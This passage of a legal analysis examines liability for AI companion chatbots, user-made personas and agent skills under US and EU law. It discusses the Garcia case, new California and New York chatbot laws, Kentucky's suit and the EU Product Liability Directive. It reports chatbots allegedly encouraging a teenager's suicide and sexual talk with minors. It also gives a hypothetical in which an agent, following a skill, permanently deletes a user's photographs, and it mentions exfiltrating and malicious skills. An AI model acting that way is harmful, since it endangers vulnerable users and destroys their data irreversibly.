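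The component theory might have failed too. In a sworn declaration attached to Garcia's testimony, Shazeer stated that the company built a new model without Google's trade secrets, code or data, and until March 2023 got most of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle. Shazeer had an interest in the outcome and by then worked for Google again, but documents could confirm or refute these claims.

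Conway's reasoning doesn't make every company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build with it, though Goldman fears the ruling could. A company that sells the same model access to thousands of developers could argue that it took no part in designing any of their products. It could still be liable if the model itself was defective, and nobody yet knows what a court would count as a defect in a language model.

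### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment. Its lawyers cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on *Dungeons & Dragons* and on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", according to Courthouse News. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia replied that a chatbot's predicted text isn't speech, and that even if it were, the Constitution wouldn't protect such harmful messages.

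Conway described the company's defence as asserting its users' right to receive speech, rather than its own right to speak. She agreed that it could raise those rights, much as a beer seller had once relied on its customers' rights to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It had compared its characters with video-game characters and with people on social media, but Conway found that it had not explained how the resemblance mattered.

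Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm written to remove posts supporting a certain view carries out a human choice about what to express. If a company instead tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets it decide which ones are hateful, it is less clear that any person has made that choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was speech.

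Conway left open whether chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires, and the company could have raised the question again with better arguments. Lawyers on Garcia's side have made her ruling sound more final than it was. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* says she concluded that the outputs lack that intent.

Goldman thinks the question was easy, since words strung together are speech by definition, and that Conway should have asked whose speech it was. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could forbid chatbots to express political views it disliked. That is a good reason to treat the output as speech, but doing so would not necessarily have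 protected Character.AI, because, as the law professor Mary Anne Franks notes in the same article, threats, incitement and sexual exploitation can also consist of words. Eugene Volokh of the Hoover Institution is more worried about juries. *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide, and Volokh doesn't want a jury to decide whether that was reasonable. But unlike a play, a chatbot's reply is composed for one person, who may have just told the chatbot that they want to die.

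### A settlement before trial

Defendants can't automatically appeal a ruling like Judge Conway's, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE asked her to permit an immediate appeal, arguing that early decisions about a new technology influence later ones. No appeals court reviewed the ruling before the case ended.

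The trial was due in November 2026, but in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, Texas and New York. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies didn't disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

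There was therefore no verdict on whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. In Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, one of Garcia's lawyers said the ruling "sets a new precedent". Other lawyers can cite it, but a trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts or even other judges in the same district.

Suits against OpenAI were still pending when the settlement became public. One concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and another concerned a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas. OpenAI denied that its products were responsible for Raine's death. Courts in those cases could decide whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech. The cases are less useful for determining liability for user-made characters, because they concern ChatGPT itself, which has no outside author to share liability.

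### Section 230 was never decided

Conway's 49-page order doesn't mention Section 230, the statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content. All Global News' *Character AI First Amendment Claim*, a reposted news story, reports that the company's motion to dismiss didn't address it either, and Bloomberg Government found in October 2025 that no defendant had yet invoked it in the chatbot cases. By contrast, Section 230 was one of the main defences in the California social media litigation.

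A likely explanation is that the two defences conflict. To use Section 230, Character Technologies would have had to argue that somebody else provided the harmful words, whereas to claim its own First Amendment right to speak, it would have had to argue that the words were its own. Goldman notes that by relying on its users' right to listen, the company avoided saying who was publishing the content.

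### One user's persona, the company's replies

Section 230 covers information from "another information content provider", which it defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can be responsible for the same text, so courts have had to decide how much a service can contribute before it loses its protection.

In Carafano v. Metrosplash (2003), a user posted a fake dating profile of an actress. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave the dating site immunity because the user had chosen every answer, even though the site's questionnaire had shaped the profile.

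The same court reached the opposite result in Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008). The site required people looking for a shared home to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination and had no immunity for that part of the service. The site kept its immunity for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked.

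In Jones v. Dirty World (2014), the Sixth Circuit protected a gossip site whose operator had selected users' posts and added remarks, because he had not contributed to what made the posts defamatory. The test is whether the service helped create the unlawful part, and helping create the page is not enough. None of these decisions binds a Florida court, and none involved software that composes its own sentences.

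A lawyer for Character.AI would start by comparing the case to the fake dating profile. One user chose to imitate Daenerys, wrote her greeting and perhaps her personality, and published her. A second user steered the conversation. On this view, the model is a tool that turns the users' instructions into dialogue, as the dating site turned answers into a profile. Millions of users can write characters that the company would never have written, and Congress passed Section 230 so that services could host other people's material without being liable for all of it.

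The family's lawyer would reply that the company's model alone generated the words Sewell read. While the dating site displayed what its user had selected, Character.AI displayed sentences that neither user had written, and the complaint alleged that custom characters rely primarily on the company's own programming and training data. The company has said much the same. *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, quotes a spokesperson as saying that a "proprietary model we continuously update and refine" drives conversations with characters. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content and so falls outside Section 230. This was only a remark during argument, but it closely follows the statute's wording.

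The family has the better argument on the facts alleged in Garcia. Nothing in the record shows that the character's author asked for sexual talk with a child or encouragement of suicide, so the model seems to have supplied the part that made the conversation harmful. With other characters the answer could change:

| Where the harm comes from | Example | Is the company likely to be immune? |
|---|---|---|
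| The author's text, shown unchanged | A greeting that makes a false accusation against a real person | Yes |
| The author's instruction, which the model carries out | A profile that tells the character to praise self-harm | Unclear, because the author supplied the aim and the model supplied the words |
| The model | A friendly character that starts a sexual conversation with a child | Probably not |
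| The app's design | No age check | Probably not |

The last row rests on Lemmon v. Snap (2021), in which parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a speeding car. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't apply because the claim treated Snap as the designer of a product and not as a publisher. Garcia's complaint about age checks has the same form. (Directories that only list software raise a different question, since they don't write what the software produces.)

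### Could the character's author be liable?

A character's author is responsible for their own text, and Section 230 doesn't protect them from liability for it. It might protect them from liability for the character's replies. The statute covers users as well as services, so an author could argue that the replies were content from another provider, Character.AI.

Strict product liability is also unlikely to apply to a hobbyist. It covers businesses that sell products, and a character's profile belongs with the ideas and expressions that Conway distinguished from products.

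That leaves negligence. Under the Florida cases Conway applied, a person who creates a foreseeable risk has a duty to reduce it, but only if they can control it. Florida doesn't normally hold one person responsible for another's suicide unless they had custody or control of that person. A character's author has little control. Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint* (2025) argues that creators do not control how the model functions. They also can't read other people's conversations or check their ages. But they can rewrite the character or take it down, so it matters a great deal whether they knew of the danger. Someone who wrote three cheerful lines about a fantasy queen would have had no reason to expect a death. It would be different if the author had left the character up after a parent wrote to say it was urging a child to self-harm.

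An author would also have a stronger First Amendment defence than the company, because a human undoubtedly wrote the profile. Courts protected the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons* on similar grounds. But in Rice v. Paladin (1997), a federal appeals court let murder victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. By analogy, the best evidence against a character's author would be a profile instructing the character to encourage suicidal users, or messages from the author stating that purpose, while a dark theme alone should not be enough.

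A plaintiff would then have to prove that the author's text made a difference. One way would be to run the same conversation on the same model without the profile and see whether the harmful replies still appear. Rodriguez and colleagues compared custom GPTs with plain ChatGPT in a similar way and found that the customisation usually made no difference. If Character.AI's model gave similar results, most authors would have a good defence. If the harmful replies appeared only with the profile, the plaintiff would have real evidence of causation, though a court would still have to consider what else was happening in the person's life.

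This test needs the old model, the profile as it stood on the day and the full conversation, which only the company is likely to have. Garcia told the Senate that her lawyers had reviewed Sewell's final messages, but that she hadn't been allowed to see them because the company called them trade secrets.

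## American chatbot laws and public enforcement

Megan Garcia's lawyers had to rely on liability rules written for physical products. California and New York now have laws written for chatbots, which mostly put the duty on whoever offers the chatbot to the public. These laws don't mention persona authors, so an author has a duty only if a general word such as "provides" covers what the author does.

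### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, a company can't escape the law by saying it never meant its chatbot to be a companion.

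The duties fall on the "operator", meaning anyone who offers a "companion chatbot platform" to a user in California. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. An operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without such a protocol.

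If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. These duties don't apply to a minor who signs up as an adult unless the operator learns their real age some other way.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a user mentions suicide in ten conversations and never receives a referral, the user's lawyer would count ten violations, while the operator's lawyer would argue that one faulty protocol is one violation.

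### Three personas under SB 243

When a user creates a character on Character.AI, the company is the operator under SB 243 because it makes the platform available. The character's author is not an operator, since writing a greeting doesn't make a platform available to anybody. An outside firm whose model Character.AI uses is not an operator either. Character.AI's list of suicide-related terms may not satisfy SB 243, because the law requires a referral when a user "expresses" suicidal ideation, and people can do that without using a listed word.

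The second persona is a "girlfriend" that a hobbyist publishes in the directory of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. OpenAI is probably the operator, because the exemption for productivity tools covers only bots used for nothing else, and a chatbot that can play a devoted girlfriend for weeks seems capable of meeting social needs. The hobbyist probably isn't an operator, for the same reason as the Character.AI author. But if the hobbyist put the same persona on their own website and paid OpenAI to supply the model, the hobbyist would be offering the platform and would need a self-harm protocol. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims likewise warns that SB 243 affects more than chatbot developers.

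The definition stops giving a clear answer with the third persona, a file that someone downloads and adds to an agent on their own computer. There are five candidates for operator:

| Candidate | Case for calling it the operator | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the persona file | Turned a general agent into a companion | Supplied text, not a platform, and can't see the conversations |
| Directory that listed the file | Made the persona available | Doesn't run any chatbot |
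| Developer of the agent software | Made the software that carries on the conversation | Has no continuing control, and users can remove its safeguards |
| Model provider, if the model runs remotely | Generates the replies and could detect talk of suicide | Supplies a model, and may not know that it is playing a companion |
| The user | Chose, installed and runs everything | Would owe the duties to themselves |

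The agent's developer is perhaps the best fit, because its software "allows a user to engage" with the companion, which is how SB 243 describes a platform. But if the user also runs an open-weight model, nobody outside the house can detect the conversations or count crisis referrals for the annual report that operators must file with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. And a parent who sets up the agent for a teenager has, on a literal reading, made a companion platform available to a user in California. It is very unlikely that the legislature wanted parents to file these reports.

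### New York's companion law

New York already had its own companion law. New York General Business Law's *§ 1701* (2026) makes it unlawful to "operate for or provide an AI companion to a user" without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts. New York General Business Law's *§ 1702* (2026) also requires that users see or hear a notice that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. This requirement covers adults too, and it applies even if no user would mistake the companion for a human.

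New York defines a companion more narrowly than California does. According to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the system must be designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general chatbot that discusses feelings only after the user raises them might fall outside this definition. If a third party's persona instructed it to ask how the user's day went, the persona would bring the chatbot under the law, but the company running the chatbot would have to supply the protocol and the notices.

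"Provide" is also a looser word than California's "platform", and arguably covers an author who publishes a companion persona. The better reading is that the author provides instructions for a companion, since only the company that runs the conversation can detect a suicidal message.

### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to AI systems of all kinds. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the reasoning is that a computer can't be held accountable, so the people who built, modified or deployed it should be.

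AB 316 does not itself make anyone liable. The plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others share the fault. An opponent could fairly object that the law changes little, because courts were never likely to excuse defendants by blaming the software. Its main use may be to stop defendants from making that argument.

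The verbs "developed", "modified" and "used" cover more parties than SB 243 does. A model provider has developed AI, and someone who runs an agent has used it. A persona's author has arguably modified it, though a court could decide that writing instructions for a model does not modify the model. A directory that only lists a skill may have done none of the three.

AB 316 bars an author from arguing in defence that the character "decided by itself" to encourage self-harm. The author may still show that the same harmful replies appear without the profile, because AB 316 expressly allows evidence about causation.

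### California's Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, whose death led to one of the lawsuits against OpenAI. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which defines an operator as a person who "makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state". The definition no longer includes the word "platform", which makes it somewhat easier to argue that the author of a published persona is an operator. However, the law still defines a companion chatbot as an AI system, and a persona that is only a page of instructions isn't an AI system.

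The duties are another reason to doubt that the legislature had authors in mind. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must:

- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and reduce the risks it finds;
- limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, with memory of past conversations and push notifications switched off, unless a parent changes these settings;
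- take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output, including romantic interest in the child, claims to be human or conscious, excessive flattery, and attempts to diagnose or treat the child.

A hobbyist could not enforce a daily limit on somebody else's app. For a site with user-made characters, it is unclear whether the first duty treats each new character as a new chatbot. If so, Character.AI would have to assess thousands of them, but operators may use a single assessment for a "comparable set" of chatbots. That makes the law workable, but it also lets a platform assess its characters as a group without ever looking closely at a dangerous one.

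Platforms that exclude children avoid most of these duties, but they must still determine users' ages, normally from information the operating system or app store supplies. Operators that don't determine ages must give all users the protections meant for children.

When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the California law lets the operator either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, instead describes alerting parents as mandatory. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years and, if practicable, notify a parent. Garcia's lawyers could see her son's final messages, but she could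 not. The duty to keep records and the law's protection of parents' data requests may therefore matter as much to families as the penalties.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children can sue over the main safety duties, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Unlike under SB 243, there is no automatic $1,000.

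Adam's Law also leaves a gap in the protection of minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without giving a date, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California bills signed in 2026. The replacement duties start six months later, so from January to June neither law will require operators to take measures against sexually explicit output or to remind children to take breaks. SB 243's self-harm protocol will still apply, as will other laws on sexual material and children.

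The bill's three authors argued in a California State Senate press release that children increasingly use chatbots that have been linked to self-harm and suicide. Children's advocacy groups backed the bill, and OpenAI said it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the March draft an "important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Later drafts, archived by CalMatters (2026), contained a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors and let families seek punitive damages, but the final summary contains neither provision. The general duty would have helped a family whose child was harmed in a way that nobody had thought to list. But it would also have left operators guessing what a jury would consider unreasonable.

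### New York's ban on "unsafe" features

New York went further on 28 October. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* identifies New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) as the bill that became law. The bill defines the operator as whoever "provides" a covered AI companion, along with that provider's affiliates and owners. A covered companion is any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, so ChatGPT clearly qualifies, with or without a girlfriend persona. Customer service and research tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics.

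From 1 January 2027, an operator may not provide 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature to under-18s. It may provide them to adults only after checking their age, and a user's own claim to be an adult isn't enough. One of these features is output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, is alive or has human emotions. A Daenerys persona offered to minors would break this rule even if it only discussed homework. A tutor persona that presented itself as a child's teacher would probably break the law too, because the law also bans suggesting a professional relationship or an authority role.

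Supporters can point out that this spares regulators from judging individual characters, which Character.AI's moderators did badly. But it is also the law's weakness, because the law bans output framed as a personal opinion along with output that promotes suicide. A court that regards chatbot replies as speech may find that much too broad. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway left open whether such replies are speech.

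The law protects only users who are not themselves acting as an operator, which partly settles how it applies to self-run agents. An adult who sets up a companion for their own use seems to have no claim to its protections, but a teenager using an agent that a parent set up might have a claim.

Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under this law. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, lists shutting down a chatbot and destroying its data among the possible penalties, and the law allows fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The law also voids any contract term that shifts this liability to someone in exchange for access to the operator's service. Character.AI's August 2025 terms, in which users promised to cover the company's losses, appear to include such a term, so the company could not use them to pass a New York fine on to a character's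 author.

The table compares the five laws. All of them cover a company that runs a companion platform.

| Law | In force | Does it cover a persona's author? | Does it cover a company that only supplies the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| New York, companion law | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| California, AB 316 | Yes | Probably, if a persona "modifies" AI | Yes |
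| California, SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027 | Unclear | Probably not |
| New York, S. 9051-B | From January 2027 | Unclear | Probably not, unless it is an affiliate of the operator |

### Kentucky's case against Character Technologies

State attorneys general can sue chatbot companies without a chatbot law. On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, in a state court (*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2026). The state alleges that the company promised child safety as a "top priority" while its chatbots encouraged suicide, had sexual conversations with minors and gave mental health advice as "psychologists" and "therapists". It also alleges that the company trained its models on children's conversations without their parents' consent. Kentucky considers ending open-ended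 chat for under-18s inadequate, because children could enter a false birth date and the Stories feature still produced romantic and violent scenes.

The complaint has five counts:

| Count | Legal basis | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kentucky Consumer Protection Act | Misleading the public about safety |
| 2 | Kentucky Consumer Protection Act | Collecting and exploiting children's data unfairly |
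| 3 | Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act | Processing data from under-13s without verified parental consent |
| 4 | State privacy statutes and the Kentucky constitution | Collecting and storing children's sensitive data without consent or enough security |
| 5 | Unjust enrichment | Profiting from subscriptions and data obtained unlawfully |

The third count mainly concerns future conduct, since the data protection act had been in force for only a week. Kentucky asked for a permanent injunction, $2,000 for each wilful violation, the company's unlawful profits, and its costs.

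Kentucky acknowledges that users make characters and publish them for others, but it didn't sue them. It argues that Section 230 doesn't protect the company because harmful dialogue comes from the company's own system and "not from a user's independent expression". But Kentucky also says that the model predicts a persona's next words from the chat history and the persona's "definition", which users write for the characters they make. The company could cite this to argue that at least some of the harmful content came from someone else.

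The deception count largely avoids this problem. If the company told parents that its app was safe when it knew otherwise, the misleading statement was its own, no matter who wrote the characters. Kentucky would not have to prove that a particular chatbot injured a particular child, as a family would in a private suit. The state also had confidential documents that the company gave to the attorney general, and parts of the complaint are redacted because they draw on them.

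Although Character.AI is in bankruptcy, the law generally lets a state continue a suit that enforces consumer protection rules. The state can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process, however, so the injunction may be worth more than the penalties. Kentucky asked for the injunction to bind the company's "successors", which could matter if the sale goes through, though buyers in bankruptcy sales usually ask the court to free them from the seller's liabilities.

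According to Levy, eight other states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT, a general chatbot, hurt children and deceived adults.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI asking, among other things, how they develop and approve characters, test for harm to children and enforce their own rules. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The question about approving characters bears most directly on third-party personas, because the answers could show what a platform knew about a character before users could chat with it.

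Two Senate bills from autumn 2025 would create national rules. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or a failure to warn. As introduced, it would also make deployers liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. A persona's author could therefore share the liability if the persona counts as a substantial modification.

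The mother of a teenager in another suit against Character.AI argued for clear liability before a Senate subcommittee that September. In *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025), she said that the company had forced the family into arbitration under a contract that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. She wanted the same liability for chatbots as for "unsafe consumer goods". The bill would restrict contract terms of this kind. But a model has far more uses than a typical consumer product, and a developer facing suits over all of them might allow fewer outside personas, including harmless ones.

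The GUARD Act, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. A.F.'s testimony supports this approach too, since her son came to harm despite screen-time limits and parental controls. But age checks would affect every adult user, and some would have to hand over identity documents to talk to a chatbot about private matters. A ban would also cut off teenagers who benefit from AI companions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar objection to California's new limits on social media, which it said would deny young people "essential information and experiences".

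Attempts to override state laws have gone less far than their supporters wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters argue that companies, especially small ones, can't follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents reply that overriding the states would leave users with almost no legal protection, because Congress has passed so little AI legislation. In late October 2026, Levy still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI".

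JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that the executive order can't override state law as an act of Congress could, though it creates legal uncertainty while courts consider challenges. The order also told officials to exempt child safety laws from their proposal for a national standard that would override state laws. That exemption would be more likely to protect Adam's Law and New York's new ban than AB 316, which isn't about children.

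## European Union law on products, platforms and AI

The European Union has no law about chatbot characters or agent skills, but three general laws affect them. The Product Liability Directive sets out when the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm the product causes. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that host other people's content. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models inside them.

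A made-up example shows how these laws fit together. Tom, a hobbyist in France, writes photo-tidy, a free skill that clears duplicate photographs from a computer. He publishes it on 10 December 2026 under an open-source licence, and a company lists it in its directory. Anna, in Germany, installs it in an agent she pays another company for. The skill treats photographs taken within the same minute as duplicates and tells the agent to keep one and permanently delete the rest. Anna loses 4,000 family photographs and has no backup.

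### When the new product rules start

As published, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026". An official correction changed this to after 8 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so products launched on the 9th are covered. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under that directive. If Tom had published photo-tidy in November, Anna would have had to address that dispute first.

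A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no visible progress. Germany has since finished. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and that it was promulgated on 27 October. The Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

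If Anna lived in Austria, she generally couldn't sue a company directly under a directive that her country had not yet put into law. An Austrian court would have to interpret the existing product liability act, from 1988, in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allowed. She might also have a claim against the Austrian state for missing the deadline to put the directive into law.

EU countries may make the rules stricter or looser only where the directive allows it. Some are proposing rules that may go beyond that limit. Denmark, for example, proposes to keep a rule under which a distributor must prove that it didn't make a defective product dangerous. This could affect directories if Danish courts treat them as distributors.

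### Whether a skill is a product

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a computer or in the cloud. The maker is liable, without proof of carelessness, if the software lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. But information such as media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" is not a product under the directive.

If photo-tidy contains a script that deletes files, that script is very probably software, because Tom supplied it to be run, not read. A skill that is only a page of English is harder to classify. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Tom could argue that his page is the same kind of bad advice.

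Anna would reply that her agent, not she, read the advice, and that the text controlled what the agent deleted, much as a program would. The directive treats design files for 3D printers and lathes as products because they control machines. But it limits that rule to files for making physical objects, which suggests that the legislators didn't mean to include every text that controls a machine. A court could treat a text-only skill as either a product or information. A persona with a name and a greeting looks more like information, though the chatbot that plays it is still software.

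### Control after release

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It can't use this defence for defects in software that it still controls, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. It is also liable if it fails to supply a security update that the product needed. The publisher of a remote MCP server can change it at any time, so it will rarely be able to avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after release.

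An agent's maker is treated as having control over another company's component, and is liable if that component is defective, when it authorised or consented to the component's connection with the agent. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a television presented as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the manufacturers of the television and the app are both liable. A manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component.

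An agent that loads any skill folder the user gives it only makes a connection possible. OpenAI's reviews and daily scans of plugins look much more like authorisation. OpenAI could answer that approving a listing is closer to recommending a brand, and the directive doesn't define the boundary between the two. If OpenAI lost that argument, a company that reviews packages would take on liability that a company with no checks avoids. That would unfortunately discourage reviews, although a company that does them should at least have fewer defects to pay for.

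Tom probably would not be liable as the manufacturer of the whole agent just because his skill changed it. The rule that treats a modifier as a manufacturer applies to someone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then supplies the modified product. Unless product safety rules set a different test, the change must go beyond what the maker's risk assessment foresaw and must increase the danger. Agent makers foresee skills, and Tom supplied only the skill. A firm that rebuilt an open-source agent and sold it as its own product would be much more likely to be liable as a manufacturer, as Januschewsky also concludes.

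### What Anna could recover

The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. Some of the harms from earlier sections would qualify and others would not:

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Conversations with a character cause a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| photo-tidy deletes family photographs | Yes, but there may be no loss to pay for if Anna can restore them free of charge |
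| photo-tidy deletes photographs that Anna also uses for work | No; it excludes data used even partly for professional purposes |
| postmark-mcp copies private emails to a stranger | No; it leaves privacy breaches to other laws |
| money-radar steers a user to a worse broker | No; it excludes purely financial loss |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, which are liable without fault for harm to people but not for financial loss. Much of the malware on ClawHub was designed to steal money or passwords, so its victims would often have to rely on some other law, even if they could find the publisher.

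The directive covers Anna's loss of data, including the cost of recovering or restoring it, but she may not receive much. Permanently lost photographs have no obvious market price, and compensation for distress depends on national law. German law generally allows it for injuries to the body or health and similar wrongs, not for lost belongings. She might get back what she paid a data recovery firm but receive nothing for the photographs themselves. Her claim can be small, because the new rules remove the €500 that claimants previously had to bear themselves for property damage.

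### What she would have to prove

Under the directive, Anna must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

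These rules would help most where a company holds the records, as Character.AI did with Sewell Setzer's final messages. Under the directive, a court can order disclosure of even a trade secret and restrict who sees it. But if Anna's agent runs entirely on her own computer, she controls whether the logs are kept, and the agent's maker may have nothing to disclose.

### Hobbyists and free software

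The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption is the clearest answer in any of the three laws, and it protects Tom. He would have a defence even without an open-source licence, because a product counts as being on "the market" only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity.

Supplying a product for free can still be a commercial activity. The directive covers free products that a business supplies for business reasons, and software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. The publisher of money-radar charged nothing but earned commissions, so its activity would be hard to call non-commercial. Januschewsky tentatively concludes that a free tool on a company's website would also fall outside the exemption.

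The exemption doesn't cover a company that builds the hobbyist's work into its own commercial product. If the maker of Anna's agent had shipped photo-tidy as part of the agent, it would be liable for the skill's defects, and Tom would still be exempt.

### When the directory is liable for a product

American courts have disagreed about when an online marketplace counts as a seller. The directive addresses this with a rule for distributors. Anna can ask a distributor to identify either a manufacturer, importer or similar business established in the EU, or whoever supplied the distributor with the product. A distributor that cannot do so within a month becomes liable itself.

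An online platform that merely acts as an intermediary faces the same one-month deadline, but only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform, or somebody under its control, supplied it. A "Verified" badge would help Anna argue that the platform appeared to be the supplier, but a publisher's name next to the badge would help the platform argue otherwise.

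OpenAI's identity checks do not fully solve the problem for OpenAI. A verified publisher in Ohio is identifiable but not established in the EU.

For photo-tidy, the directory probably owes nothing under this rule, because Tom isn't a trader. Anna could argue that the directory is a distributor in its own right, since it supplies skills as part of its business even when their authors are hobbyists. The directive is unclear on whether a product can be non-commercial for its author but commercial for the company that passes it on.

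### The hosting exemption

Under the DSA, a service that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content if it doesn't know the content is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. In a claim for damages, the service can also lose this exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. EU law forbids a general duty to monitor everything users upload, but services that check voluntarily do not lose the exemption just for checking. A directory's review might therefore count as consent under the Product Liability Directive without removing the DSA exemption. If the review finds illegal content, the directory must act quickly to keep the exemption.

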